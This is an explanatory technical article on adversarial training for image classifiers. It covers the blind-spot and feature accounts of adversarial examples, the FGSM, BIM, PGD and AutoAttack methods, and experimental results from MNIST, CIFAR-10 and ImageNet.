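# Adversarial training of neural network classifiers with single-step and iterative adversarial examples

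## Adversarial examples as blind spots in the training data

Adversarial training is a method of making machine-learning classifiers resist inputs deliberately altered to fool them. Changes too faint for a person to notice often make a classifier mislabel a photograph it had labelled correctly. Researchers call the altered photograph an adversarial example. Adversarial training produces such examples while the classifier is learning and adds them, with their correct labels, to its training data.

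*Using Single-Step Adversarial Training to Defend Iterative Adversarial Examples* (Liu, Khalil and Khreishah, 2020) describes adversarial training as treating adversarial examples as blind spots and retraining the classifier on them. The term "blind spots" comes from the 2013 paper that named adversarial examples, and it implies that the training data leave gaps close to ordinary images, where the classifier makes errors. Later experiments support this explanation for some adversarial examples and contradict it for many others, which affects what to expect from retraining.

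### Classifiers, attacks and datasets

An image classifier takes the pixel values of an image and returns one label from a fixed list. A neural network computes this label using its weights, which are adjustable numbers, often millions of them. A loss function measures how badly the network's output fits the true label of a training image, and it is low when the network gives that label a high probability. The gradient of the loss with respect to the weights shows which way to shift each weight to reduce the loss, and training consists of many small shifts of this kind.

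The same calculation can be applied to the image. With the weights held fixed, the gradient of the loss with respect to the input gives one number for each pixel value, showing how fast the loss rises as that value increases. Changing the pixel values in the direction that raises the loss pushes the classifier towards a mistake. Computing this gradient requires the network's weights, which most research on adversarial training assumes the attacker knows. Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning*, call such an attack "whitebox", and "non-targeted" if the attacker accepts any wrong label.

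The perturbation budget, written epsilon, limits how much the attacker may change any single pixel value. A common budget for small colour photographs is 8/255, or eight of the 255 steps between darkest and brightest. The limit applies to each pixel separately, so the attacker may change every pixel by the full amount. The budget has to be small enough that the true label stays the same.

Clean accuracy is the share of unchanged test images that the classifier labels correctly, and robust accuracy is the share it labels correctly after an attack has altered them. Robust accuracy depends on the attack used, since a weak attack misses errors that a stronger one would find.

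Four datasets recur in this research. MNIST has 60,000 training and 10,000 test images of handwritten digits, all 28-by-28-pixel greyscale. Fashion-MNIST has the same format but shows items of clothing. CIFAR-10 consists of 32-by-32-pixel colour photographs in ten classes, including airplanes, frogs and trucks. The usual competition version of ImageNet has 1,000 classes and more than 1.2 million training photographs, so any extra computation per image adds a lot to the total training time.

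### Where the term comes from

In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) tested the assumption that a network that labels a training image correctly should also correctly label every image within some small distance of it, because tiny changes do not normally turn one object into another. They found that deep networks violate this smoothness assumption near almost every image they tried.

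Random noise rarely reveals adversarial examples. On one small MNIST network, Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, on a scale where pixels run from 0 to 1, caused no errors on the training images. An optimisation procedure found distortions for the same network that averaged 0.058 and caused errors on every training image. Noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits hardly readable, but the network still classified about half of them correctly. Szegedy and colleagues therefore described adversarial examples as low-probability "pockets" that sampling around an image rarely hits. Training and test sets are also samples, so a network can score well on both even if there are errors close to every image. They suggested as a possible explanation that the errors resemble the rational numbers, which make up a vanishing share of the number line yet lie near every point on it.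 They did not know how often such errors occur.

To find the pockets they set up a search. Given an image *x* and a wrong label *l*, they looked for the smallest change *r* that makes the network answer *l* while all pixels stay in their valid range. That problem is too hard to solve exactly, so they minimised a substitute:

$$c\,|r| + \text{loss}(x+r,\ l)$$

The constant *c* sets how much the size of the change matters relative to its success. The minimisation used L-BFGS, an optimiser that estimates a function's curvature as well as its slope. Finding the right *c* required a further search, so every adversarial image took several optimisation runs. Tabacof and Valle's own version, in *Exploring the Space of Adversarial Images* (2015), allowed up to 150 optimiser iterations for each trial value of *c*.

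The errors also carried over to networks trained on different images. Szegedy and colleagues split the MNIST training set into two halves and trained networks on each. They took distortions made for a network trained on one half, enlarged them to a standard deviation of 0.1, and applied them to images shown to a network trained on the other half. That network misclassified 43% of the images. Random noise of the same size produced an error rate of 2.7%.

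This led them to retrain a network with adversarial examples. They kept a pool of these examples, continually replaced a random part of it with newly generated ones, and mixed the pool into the original MNIST training set throughout. The network, with two hidden layers of 100 units, reached a test error below 1.2%, compared with 1.6% for a network of that size trained with weight decay alone (a penalty on large weights) and around 1.3% with dropout, which switches off random units during training. The gain appeared only when they also perturbed the outputs of the hidden layers and trained the layers above on the results. These errors were all measured on clean images, so the experiment showed that adversarial examples could improve ordinary generalisation, but not whether the retrained network resisted a new attack.

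### Retraining as a loop

Szegedy and colleagues compared their procedure to hard-negative mining, a routine in computer vision in which researchers find the examples that the current model handles worst, give them more emphasis, and train again. Liu and colleagues write adversarial training as two alternating steps. In the search step, the weights θ stay fixed and the attack looks for a permitted change δ that makes the classifier *C* wrong about an image *x* with true label *y*:

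$$\delta_{i+1} = \arg\max_{\delta \in \Delta}\ \mathbf{1}[\,C(x+\delta\,;\theta_i) \neq y\,]$$

In the update step, the change stays fixed and training adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the changed image, under its original label:

$$\theta_{i+1} = \arg\min_{\theta}\ L(x+\delta_{i+1},\, y,\, \theta)$$

Then the search begins again with the new weights, and the two steps alternate until the weights settle. In practice, implementations approximate both steps. Misclassification is yes-or-no, so it gives the search no slope to follow, and the search raises the loss instead. The weights usually get one small update per batch of images before the next search, because fully minimizing the loss each time would take far too long.

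Adversarial training gives each adversarial example the label of the original image, so nobody has to label the new images by hand. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) compares this to active learning, with a simple rule replacing the human labeller. The rule is reliable only when the perturbation limit is too small to change what the image shows.

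Adversarial training resembles data augmentation, the practice of adding shifted, cropped or mirrored copies of the training images. But augmentation draws its changes from a fixed distribution, regardless of what the network currently gets wrong, and it imitates variation that people expect in real test images. Adversarial perturbations hardly ever occur naturally. Goodfellow and colleagues also tested whether training on random noise would protect a network. They trained MNIST networks on images with random changes of up to 0.25 per pixel and then attacked them with the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which takes a single gradient step. The error rates were 86.2% and 90.4% for two kinds of noise, compared with 89.4% for a network trained without noise. Random noise has no preferred direction, so its effects on the network's output cancel out on average.

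The blind spots also move as the weights change. After Goodfellow and colleagues retrained a network on FGSM examples, the new network misclassified only 19.6% of the examples made against the original. The original misclassified 40.9% of the examples made against the new network, less than half its error rate on examples made against itself. The two networks had partly different blind spots. A set of adversarial images prepared in advance would lose most of its usefulness during training, so new ones have to be generated as the network trains, which is why the amount of computation this takes matters so much.

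### Pockets or broad regions

Goodfellow and colleagues moved an MNIST digit steadily along the FGSM direction and recorded the network's outputs. The network misclassified the digit over a wide, unbroken stretch. If adversarial examples were scattered like the rational numbers, a small change to the input would usually have restored the right label. Goodfellow and colleagues argue that errors fill broad regions because networks respond to their inputs in a largely linear way, and that correct classification occurs only in a thin layer around natural images.

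Tabacof and Valle tested whether adversarial images keep their wrong labels under random noise. They made 125 adversarial images for each of three classifiers, two trained on MNIST and one on ImageNet, then added noise at a range of strengths and checked the label over 100 draws at each strength. Removing the wrong label from every image took noise considerably stronger than the distortion that had caused the error. The errors are therefore not isolated points, although the adversarial images' labels were less stable under noise than those of the unaltered originals.

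These regions are too wide to be called pockets, but they are still blind spots. Random sampling can miss a wide region if it lies in a specific direction, because in a space of hundreds or thousands of dimensions a random step hardly moves along any given direction. Wide regions make retraining easier, because one adversarial example can represent a whole neighbourhood and a rough search is enough, whereas Szegedy and colleagues searched for the nearest error. But the network has to change how it responds along an entire direction, and Goodfellow and colleagues expect a clear benefit only from models with the capacity to do that. A purely linear classifier lacks this capacity, since it cannot stay constant around each training image and still give different images different outputs.

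### Features that do predict labels

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) raise a more radical objection in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, arguing that many adversarial examples are not gaps in the data. They define a feature as any function *f* that turns an image into a number. For an image *x* with label *y*, either +1 or −1, a feature is useful if it correlates with the label, so that the average of *y·f(x)* is above zero. It is robust if that average stays above zero after an attacker has made the worst permitted change to every image. Ordinary training rewards only accuracy, so the network also learns features that are useful but not robust, and an attacker can reverse their correlation with the label.

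In the main experiment of "Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features", Ilyas et al. (2019) slightly altered each CIFAR-10 training image so that a trained network put it in a different class, then relabelled the image with that class. To a person, the new training set looks mislabelled throughout. They then trained a new network on this set and tested it on ordinary images with true labels. If the alterations had only exploited gaps peculiar to the first network, the second should have learned nothing useful. It scored 63.3% when the new classes were random and 43.7% when each class was changed to another by a fixed rule, compared with 10% for guessing.

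The fixed-rule figure is more trustworthy. In *Robust Feature Leakage*, Goh (2019) trained a linear classifier on robust features alone. It got 23.5% from the random version, so some visible content had leaked into those labels, but only 6.81%, which is below chance, from the fixed-rule version. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* and obtained 62.0% and 33.4%.

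Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, showed that blind spots exist as well by searching for changes that fool one network while ten others, trained on the same task, keep giving the right answer. These examples fooled a newly trained network into the intended class 0.8% of the time, compared with 52.1% for examples from projected gradient descent (PGD), a standard attack of many small steps. A network trained on the examples, relabelled with the intended class, learned nothing useful about real CIFAR-10 images, scoring 2.5% on them. Nakkiran also built a toy task of telling nearly black squares from nearly white ones, with a tenth of the labels wrong. A simple classifier can withstand changes of 0.9 per pixel on this task, but a network trained until it had memorised the wrong labels failed at 0.01. Ilyas and colleagues accepted these results and replied that they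 had never claimed features were the only cause.

The share of errors due to each cause depends on the budget. Crawford and colleagues trained four more copies of each network from different random starting weights and measured how far an adversarial change shifted the copies' combined output. A small shift means the error is specific to one set of weights and is a blind spot in the narrow sense, while a large shift means the change altered something that all the networks use. The table gives their CIFAR-10 results under a 100-step PGD attack, with successful attacks that score below 0.10 on their scale counted as blind spots.

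| Budget | Ordinary training: robust accuracy | Ordinary training: blind spots among successful attacks | Adversarial training: robust accuracy | Adversarial training: blind spots among successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 66.5% | 64.3% | – | – |
| 3/255 | 3.7% | 39.6% | – | – |
| 5/255 | 0.7% | 14.5% | 78.8% | 42.8% |
| 8/255 | 0.7% | 0.2% | 61.6% | 36.6% |
| 16/255 | – | – | 14.2% | 24.5% |
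| 32/255 | – | – | 1.4% | 3.5% |

The cut-off is a choice, and Crawford and colleagues expect a continuum between the two kinds, but the trend is steep. At 8/255, the budget that most CIFAR-10 work uses, almost none of the successful attacks on an ordinary network are blind spots in this narrow sense. Adversarial training protects against both kinds and roughly quadruples the average change an attacker needs to manipulate shared features, from 0.013 to 0.051 per pixel.

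Non-robust features may not deserve to be called features. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) trained networks on images containing only non-robust features. On Tiny-ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet, supervised learning kept 64.5% of its accuracy on natural images, while contrastive learning, which doesn't use labels, kept 7.4%. Li and colleagues regard the features as shortcuts tied to one way of learning. This distinction matters little to a defender who trains with labels, because an attacker can exploit a shortcut that many networks share just as easily as a real feature.

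On the feature account, retraining teaches the network to give up signals that work on clean images. Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, showed this in a small artificial model with 100 features to encode. An attack could overwhelm 70 of them, and adversarial training discarded exactly those 70. On real images the evidence is indirect, and it suggests that filtering the data once is no substitute for adversarial training. Ilyas and colleagues used an adversarially trained network to filter CIFAR-10 down to the features it relied on, then trained a new network on the filtered images with ordinary training. Against an attack with a limit on the total size of the change, the new network's robust accuracy was 21.85%, compared with zero for ordinary training on the original images and 70.90% for adversarial training. Under a per-pixel budget of 8/255, Crawford and colleagues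 found only 2.0% for such a network, and they traced the shortfall to the return of non-robust features.

The two accounts also imply different effects of retraining on clean accuracy. If retraining fills gaps in the data, clean accuracy should stay the same or improve, as it did for Szegedy and colleagues on MNIST. If retraining makes the classifier give up useful signals, clean accuracy should fall, as it did on CIFAR-10, from 95.25% to 90.83% in the experiments of Ilyas and colleagues and from 94.1% to 87.8% in those of Crawford and colleagues.

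## How single-step and iterative adversarial examples are made

The L-BFGS search of Szegedy and colleagues is a slow way to supply fresh adversarial examples throughout training. Later methods use the gradient of the loss with respect to the image, and they differ mainly in how often they compute it. Single-step methods compute the gradient once and use it to make the whole change to the image. Iterative methods repeatedly make a small change and recompute the gradient at the new image, which takes more computation but works better when the loss curves.

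### One gradient step

Let *L(x)* be the loss on an image *x* under its true label, with the weights held fixed, and let *g* be its gradient, with one entry *gᵢ* for each pixel value. For a small change δ, the loss is roughly linear:

$$L(x+\delta) \approx L(x) + \sum_i g_i\,\delta_i$$

FGSM, which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, picks the δ that makes the right-hand side as large as possible while no pixel value changes by more than ε. The permitted changes form a box around the image. Each pixel value has its own limit, so the terms of the sum can be maximised one at a time. If *gᵢ* is positive, the best choice is δᵢ = +ε, and if it is negative, the best choice is δᵢ = −ε. Either way the term contributes ε|*gᵢ*|. The best change and the predicted rise in loss are therefore

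$$\delta = \varepsilon \cdot \text{sign}(g), \qquad \text{predicted rise} = \varepsilon \sum_i |g_i|$$

The change depends only on the signs of the gradient. A pixel value that hardly matters moves as far as one that matters a great deal, because the attacker loses nothing by moving it. A final clipping step keeps the pixel values in their valid range. The method needs only one gradient per image and handles a whole batch at once. For these reasons, *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (Nicolae, Sinn and colleagues, 2018), the manual of a widely used software library, calls it a popular choice for adversarial training.

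For example, suppose a linear classifier computes the score 2*x₁* − 3*x₂* + *x₃* − 0.5 and predicts class A when the score is positive. The input (0.6, 0.2, 0.4) belongs to class A and scores 0.5. With a budget of 0.1, the attacker lowers *x₁* and *x₃*, which have positive weights, and raises *x₂*, which has a negative weight, giving (0.5, 0.3, 0.3). The score falls by 0.1 × (2 + 3 + 1) = 0.6, to −0.1, so the classifier gives the wrong answer.

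The usual loss for such a classifier, log(1 + e^(−score)), is slightly curved, so the linear formula predicts a rise of 0.23 when the actual rise is 0.27. The direction is still the best one available, because this loss always rises as the score falls and no other change in the box lowers the score further. Goodfellow and colleagues point out that FGSM therefore finds the exact worst permitted change for logistic regression.

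"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" also uses the linear case to explain why adversarial examples exist. If an image has *n* pixel values and the weights have average magnitude *m*, FGSM shifts the score by ε*mn*. The limit on each pixel's change, ε, does not depend on image size, but the shift grows with the number of pixels, so many invisible changes can add up to a large one. The shift from random changes typically grows only with the square root of *n*. For a 784-pixel MNIST digit and weights of equal size, FGSM moves the score 28 times as far as a typical random choice of signs.

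A logistic regression model that distinguished handwritten 3s from 7s with a 1.6% error rate misclassified 99% of them after FGSM changes of 0.25 per pixel. The attack also works on deep networks because they are close enough to linear. Goodfellow and colleagues attribute this near-linearity to designers choosing components that behave linearly to make training easier. A convolutional network on preprocessed CIFAR-10 images misclassified 87.15% of FGSM examples with a budget of 0.1, and gave the wrong labels an average probability of 96.6%.

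### When the loss curves

High error rates show that the linear approximation is often good enough to cause a mistake, but not that it finds the worst change in the box. Suppose a single pixel has a budget of 1, and changing its value by *d* raises the loss by 4*d*(1 − *d*). The slope at *d* = 0 is 4, so FGSM moves by the full budget to *d* = 1, where the linear approximation predicts a rise of 4. The actual rise there is zero, because the loss peaks at *d* = 0.5 and then falls back to its starting value.

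Steps of 0.25 do better. The first reaches *d* = 0.25, where the loss has risen by 0.75 and the slope is still positive. The second reaches the peak at *d* = 0.5, where the loss has risen by 1 in total. The search stops there because the slope, and therefore its sign, is zero.

The step size matters, though. With steps of 0.2, the search passes 0.2 and 0.4, overshoots to 0.6, and then alternates between 0.6 and 0.4 indefinitely, with a rise of 0.96.

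Large image classifiers have this curvature too. In *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017) compared the changes that single-step and iterative attacks made to the same images, using an Inception v3 ImageNet classifier that had not been adversarially trained. The average cosine similarity between the two changes was 0.13, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions.

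### Many small steps

The basic iterative method (BIM) comes from Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*. It starts at the original image *x* and repeats a small FGSM step of size α:

$$x_0 = x, \qquad x_{k+1} = \text{Clip}_{x,\varepsilon}\big\{\,x_k + \alpha \cdot \text{sign}(\nabla L(x_k))\,\big\}$$

Clipping moves each pixel value in the new image to the nearest value that is within ε of the original and between 0 and 255. This is a projection, meaning a move to the closest point inside the box of permitted values.

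If a pixel value starts at 100, with a budget of 8 and steps of 2, four upward steps take it to 108. A fifth would take it to 110, but clipping returns it to 108. If the gradient then changes sign, the next step takes it down to 106. A pixel value can therefore end anywhere in its permitted range, whereas FGSM sends it to the edge unless its gradient is exactly zero.

Kurakin and colleagues used steps of 1 on the 0–255 scale and set the number of steps to the smaller of ε + 4 and 1.25ε, which gives 10 steps for a budget of ε = 8. This was enough to reach the edge of the box while keeping the computation manageable. They compared the methods on all 50,000 ImageNet validation images, using Inception v3. FGSM halved the accuracy even at the smallest budget. Larger budgets reduced it little further until about 32, beyond which the noise began to destroy the image. BIM caused more errors than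 FGSM at budgets below 48.

A targeted version of the attack steps towards the class that the network considers least likely. ImageNet contains many near-identical classes, so an untargeted attack may only make the network mistake one breed of sled dog for another. The targeted version made the network misclassify most images even when the allowed perturbation was fairly small.

The title of their paper refers to a different experiment, in which they printed adversarial images on an office printer, photographed them with a phone under ordinary indoor lighting, and classified the photographs. The network still misclassified a large fraction of them, although they had not designed the attack to account for the camera.

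Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes the same steps as BIM but starts from a random point in the box. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, used it to explore how the loss varies around an image. An attack proceeds as follows:

1. Add a random change of between −ε and +ε to every pixel value.
2. Compute the gradient at the current image and move every pixel value by α in the direction that raises the loss.
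3. Clip the total change to ±ε and the pixel values to their valid range.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a set number of times, then, if the computing budget allows, start again from another random point and keep the most damaging result.

Restarts help because the loss has many separate peaks inside the box, and the starting point determines which one the search climbs. Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several MNIST and CIFAR-10 images. The peaks they found were far apart but very similar in height. Some of the changes that PGD found pointed against the gradient at the original image, so FGSM could not have found them. The researchers conjectured from the similar heights that no attack relying on gradients alone would find much higher peaks than PGD does. They acknowledged that isolated higher peaks might exist, and that their experiments could only show that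 such peaks are hard to find.

The names are not entirely settled. BIM also uses projection, so it is a form of projected gradient descent (PGD), and Nicolae and colleagues implement it as PGD without the random start. Liu and colleagues call examples made with the random start "Madry examples".

### A random move before a single step

R+FGSM, from Tramèr and colleagues, borrows the random start but still computes only one gradient. It first moves every pixel value up or down at random by α, which is smaller than ε, and then spends the rest of the budget on a gradient step from the new point:

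$$x' = x + \alpha \cdot \text{sign}(\mathcal{N}(0, I)), \qquad x_{\text{adv}} = x' + (\varepsilon-\alpha)\cdot \text{sign}(\nabla L(x'))$$

The two moves together change each pixel value by at most ε. The random move changes every pixel value by exactly α, so it ends at a corner of a smaller box, whereas PGD can start anywhere inside the full box.

Tramèr and colleagues tested adding a random move before the single step on 10,000 ImageNet images, with a budget of 16/256 and α equal to half of it. They used attacks that targeted the least likely class. On the ordinary Inception v3, the single step alone produced an error rate of 69.6%. Adding a second gradient step raised the error rate more than adding a random move did, to 86.3% compared with 80.0%.

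The order changed on an Inception v3 model trained with single-step adversarial examples. The plain single-step attack produced an error rate of 26.6%, compared with 58.3% for two gradient steps and 64.8% for a random move followed by one gradient step. Starting with a random move helped the attacker more than starting with a gradient step, which is a sign of gradient masking.

### The notation BIM(n1,n2)

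Papers report the step size and number of steps of an iterative attack in different ways. Liu and colleagues write BIM(n1,n2) for an attack that takes n2 steps of size ε/n1, where ε is the perturbation budget. On MNIST with a budget of 0.3, BIM(10,10) takes ten steps of 0.03, just enough to reach the edge of the budget. FGSM is BIM(1,1). The same notation works for PGD, with "Madry" in place of "BIM". The CIFAR-10 settings of Mądry and colleagues, seven steps of 2 with a budget of 8, are Madry(4,7), and their MNIST settings, 40 steps of 0.01 with a budget of 0.3, are Madry(30,40).

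In both cases n2 is larger than n1, so the steps would exceed the budget ε if they all went in the same direction. Liu and colleagues call this over-perturbation, but the name is misleading because a correct projection keeps the total change within ε. The extra steps let pixel values cross the box or turn back after reaching an edge.

The formula that Liu and colleagues print would not keep the change within ε, however:

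$$\delta_{i+1} = \text{clip}_{[-\varepsilon,\varepsilon]}\Big[\tfrac{\varepsilon}{n_1}\,\text{sign}(\nabla L(x_i))\Big], \qquad x_{i+1} = \text{clip}_{[0,1]}[\,x_i + \delta_{i+1}\,]$$

The first clip applies to the individual step. A step of ε/n1 is never larger than ε, so this clip has no effect, and the second one only keeps pixel values valid. Nothing limits the total, which can grow to ε × n2/n1. For BIM(10,40) on MNIST, one of the attacks in their evaluation, that is 1.2, more than the whole range from black to white. An attacker with that much freedom could turn every digit into the same grey square. The standard method clips the total change:

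$$x_{i+1} = \text{clip}_{[0,1]}\Big[\,x + \text{clip}_{[-\varepsilon,\varepsilon]}\big(x_i + \tfrac{\varepsilon}{n_1}\,\text{sign}(\nabla L(x_i)) - x\big)\Big]$$

The error is probably in the printed formula, not in the experiments. Liu and colleagues state that the total change stays within the budget, and they generated their adversarial examples with the CleverHans software library. That library's version of BIM clips every intermediate image to within ε of the original, according to *Technical Report on the cleverhans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (Papernot, Faghri and colleagues, 2016).

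The problem did not arise in an earlier paper by the same researchers, *Using Intuition from Empirical Properties to Simplify Adversarial Training Defense* (Liu, Khalil and Khreishah, 2019), because its BIM(N) takes N steps of ε/N, which cannot add up to more than ε. Its BIM(10) is therefore BIM(10,10) in the later notation. On MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, the researchers found that dividing the same total perturbation into more and smaller steps soon stopped making the attack stronger. The accuracy of networks trained on BIM examples levelled off at about five steps on MNIST and ten on Fashion-MNIST.

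### Stronger attacks as tests

Measured robust accuracy is an upper limit on the true figure because a weak attack misses errors. Additional attacks can lower the measured figure but never raise it. The table shows this for an MNIST network that Mądry and colleagues trained on PGD examples, with a budget of 0.3.

| Attack | Starting points | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 98.8% |
| FGSM | – | 95.6% |
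| PGD, 40 steps | 1 | 93.2% |
| PGD, 100 steps | 1 | 91.8% |
| PGD, 40 steps | 20 | 90.4% |
| PGD, 100 steps | 20 | 89.3% |

Their CIFAR-10 network scored 56.1% against FGSM, 50.0% against seven PGD steps and 45.8% against twenty. *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019) reports that restarts help more against networks trained to be robust, because restarting makes the search cover more of the box.

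More steps strengthen an iterative attack only while the loss is still rising. Durgule (2026), in *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, attacked Fashion-MNIST networks with 20 steps of ε/4, and the loss levelled off before the last step. The average loss curves looked similar for adversarially trained networks with very different robust accuracy. A flat curve therefore shows that the particular attack has stopped improving, but it is weak evidence of how robust the network is.

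Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, traced many of PGD's failures to its fixed step size and to the loss it maximises. To address the fixed step size, they proposed Auto-PGD, which starts with steps of 2ε and checks its progress at set points. If fewer than three quarters of the recent steps raised the loss, or if the best result has stopped improving, it halves the step and returns to the best image so far. In the one-pixel example, halving the step from 0.2 to 0.1 would take the search from 0.4 to the peak at 0.5.

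The loss causes problems when a network is very confident. A network computes a raw score for each class and converts the scores into probabilities. The usual training loss, cross-entropy, is the negative logarithm of the true class's probability, and its gradient shrinks towards zero as that probability approaches 1. For example, if the raw scores are 5, 3 and 1, with the true class first, the true class has a probability of 0.87. Multiplying all the network's scores by ten doesn't change any predicted label, but it brings this probability within about two billionths of 1, and the gradient almost vanishes. The attack then fails for numerical reasons, although the network still misclassifies exactly the same inputs.

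Croce and Hein replace cross-entropy with the difference of logits ratio (DLR), where "logits" are the raw scores. For a correctly classified image it is

$$\text{DLR} = -\,\frac{z_{1} - z_{2}}{z_{1} - z_{3}}$$

where *z₁*, *z₂* and *z₃* are the three highest scores in order. In the example it equals −0.5 before and after the multiplication. Across 43 networks, switching Auto-PGD from cross-entropy to DLR lowered the average robust accuracy from 54.00% to 48.53%. The improved step sizes mattered less: with cross-entropy, the best conventional form of PGD had already brought it down to 54.84%.

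AutoAttack combines four attacks, with settings that stay the same for every network:

- Auto-PGD on cross-entropy, with one run of 100 steps.
- Auto-PGD on a targeted form of DLR, which aims in turn at the nine wrong classes with the highest scores.
- FAB, the fast adaptive boundary attack, which looks for the smallest change that alters the label, again with nine target classes.
- Square Attack, which uses no gradients. It tries random changes and keeps those that help, with up to 5,000 queries to the network.

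An image counts as correctly classified only if all four attacks fail on it. The next table shows the value of combining such different searches. It gives accuracy under each attack for the networks of Mądry and colleagues and for two other CIFAR-10 defenses in the same test, one by Atzmon and colleagues and one by Xiao and colleagues.

| Network | Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | Auto-PGD, DLR | FAB | Square Attack | All four |
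|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry, MNIST | 90.57% | 90.57% | 93.69% | 88.56% | 88.50% |
| Mądry, CIFAR-10 | 44.75% | 44.28% | 44.75% | 53.10% | 44.04% |
| Atzmon, CIFAR-10 | 79.67% | 41.16% | 40.73% | 47.99% | 40.22% |
| Xiao, CIFAR-10 | 39.99% | 32.34% | 79.28% | 20.44% | 18.50% |

Attacking the Atzmon network with cross-entropy alone would have made it look nearly twice as robust as it was. Dividing the network's scores by a constant made ordinary PGD work much better. On the Xiao network, FAB found no errors, while the attack without gradients worked best. Of the 49 non-random defenses that Croce and Hein tested, 48 had lower robust accuracy than reported, 13 of them by more than ten percentage points. They recommend AutoAttack as a minimum test, since an attack designed for a particular defense may find more errors.

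AutoAttack remains the standard tool of RobustBench, the main public ranking of robust classifiers, according to *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026). It takes a lot of compute, so researchers sometimes shorten it. The evaluation in *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) leaves out FAB, takes 40 steps instead of the standard 100, and uses a quarter of the test images, on the grounds that vulnerable images are usually misclassified early in the attack. That is reasonable for comparing networks within one paper. But leaving out an attack cannot lower the measured accuracy, so these figures may make a network look more robust than the full test would.

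## Retraining on FGSM examples

Goodfellow and colleagues introduced FGSM partly as a fast way to generate training examples. The resulting adversarial training method, FGSM-Adv, generates each adversarial example with one FGSM step. It is an early method that researchers now use mainly as a baseline. *FastAT Benchmark* (Pan and Yao, 2026) compares it with about twenty other methods on CIFAR-10. Under AutoAttack, FGSM-Adv scores 37.3%, while PGD training with averaged weights scores 50.5%.

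### One update

An update starts with a batch of training images and the network's current weights:

1. Compute the loss on the clean images and its gradient with respect to the pixel values.
2. Use this gradient to make an FGSM version of every image.
3. Compute the loss on the changed images, keeping their original labels.
4. Average the two losses, compute the gradient of the average with respect to the weights, and adjust the weights as in ordinary training.

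Goodfellow and colleagues write the averaged loss as

$$\tilde J(\theta,x,y) = \alpha\,J(\theta,x,y) + (1-\alpha)\,J\big(\theta,\ x+\varepsilon\,\text{sign}(\nabla_x J(\theta,x,y)),\ y\big)$$

where *J* is the ordinary loss and α is the weight of the clean images. They set α to 0.5 in all their experiments, a first guess that worked well enough for them not to try others. The clean images' forward and backward pass supplies the pixel gradient as well, so an update costs roughly twice as much as in ordinary training.

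The weights θ also appear inside the sign function, so the examples go out of date as the weights change. For the linear classifier with weights 2, −3 and 1, FGSM lowers *x₁* and *x₃* and raises *x₂* by 0.1 each, reducing the score by 0.6. If training then changes the third weight to −1, the lowered *x₃* in the stored example raises the score, so the total reduction is only 0.4. A new FGSM step would raise *x₃* instead and reduce the score by 0.6 again. Training on stored examples would therefore prepare the network for a weaker attack than FGSM with the current weights.

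Step 4 treats the change to the image as fixed. The sign function is flat everywhere except at zero, where it jumps, so no useful gradient passes through it, and the update does not account for how the attack will change with the new weights. Goodfellow and colleagues also tried changes to the image that vary smoothly with the weights, such as adding the scaled gradient itself, so that training could account for this effect. These improved generalisation much less, perhaps because the resulting examples were easier to classify correctly.

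For logistic regression, the effect of training on FGSM examples has an exact formula. With labels *y* of +1 or −1, weights *w* and bias *b*, the worst permitted change reduces the margin by ε‖*w*‖₁, where ‖*w*‖₁ is the sum of the weights' absolute values. Training therefore minimises the average of

$$\log\big(1+\exp(\varepsilon\|w\|_1 - y(w\cdot x+b))\big)$$

(Goodfellow and colleagues' printed formula also multiplies the penalty by *y*, which is correct only for *y* = +1.) Adversarial training resembles L1 weight decay, which adds a penalty proportional to ‖*w*‖₁ to the loss. But here the penalty is inside the loss function, and its effect fades once the classifier is confident. With the original three weights and a budget of 0.1, the penalty is 0.6. It raises the loss by 0.27 on an image with a margin of 0.5, but by only about 0.005 on one with a margin of 5. For given weights, weight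 decay adds the same penalty in both cases. On MNIST, a network with an L1 coefficient of just 0.0025 on the first layer stayed above 5% error on the training set, and smaller coefficients didn't help. Adversarial training with a budget of 0.25 worked well on the same task.

### Results on MNIST

Goodfellow and colleagues used maxout networks, in which each unit outputs the largest of several linear functions, and trained them with dropout. Adversarial training reduced the clean test error of a network with 240 units per layer from 0.94% to 0.84%. That is ten fewer mistakes on 10,000 test images, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

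*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* reports that this network still misclassified some adversarial versions of its own training images, which suggested that it was too small. Goodfellow and colleagues widened the layers to 1,600 units and changed the rule for when to stop training. Originally, they stopped once the error on clean validation images, which are held back from training, had not fallen for 100 passes through the data. Under adversarial training, that error levelled off while the error on FGSM versions of the same images was still changing, so they used the adversarial error to choose the number of passes. They then retrained on all 60,000 images. Four of five runs had a clean test error of 0.77% and the fifth had 0.83%, an average of 0.782%.

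The drop in error from 0.94% to 0.782% therefore came with a wider network and a new stopping rule as well as adversarial training. Width alone does not explain the drop, because without adversarial training the wider network overfitted slightly and had an error of 1.14%. The effect of the stopping rule is harder to judge because Goodfellow and colleagues report no run that isolates it. The average error of 0.782% was the best published result on MNIST for methods that use no information about how the pixels are arranged, although it was statistically indistinguishable from an earlier method's 0.79%.

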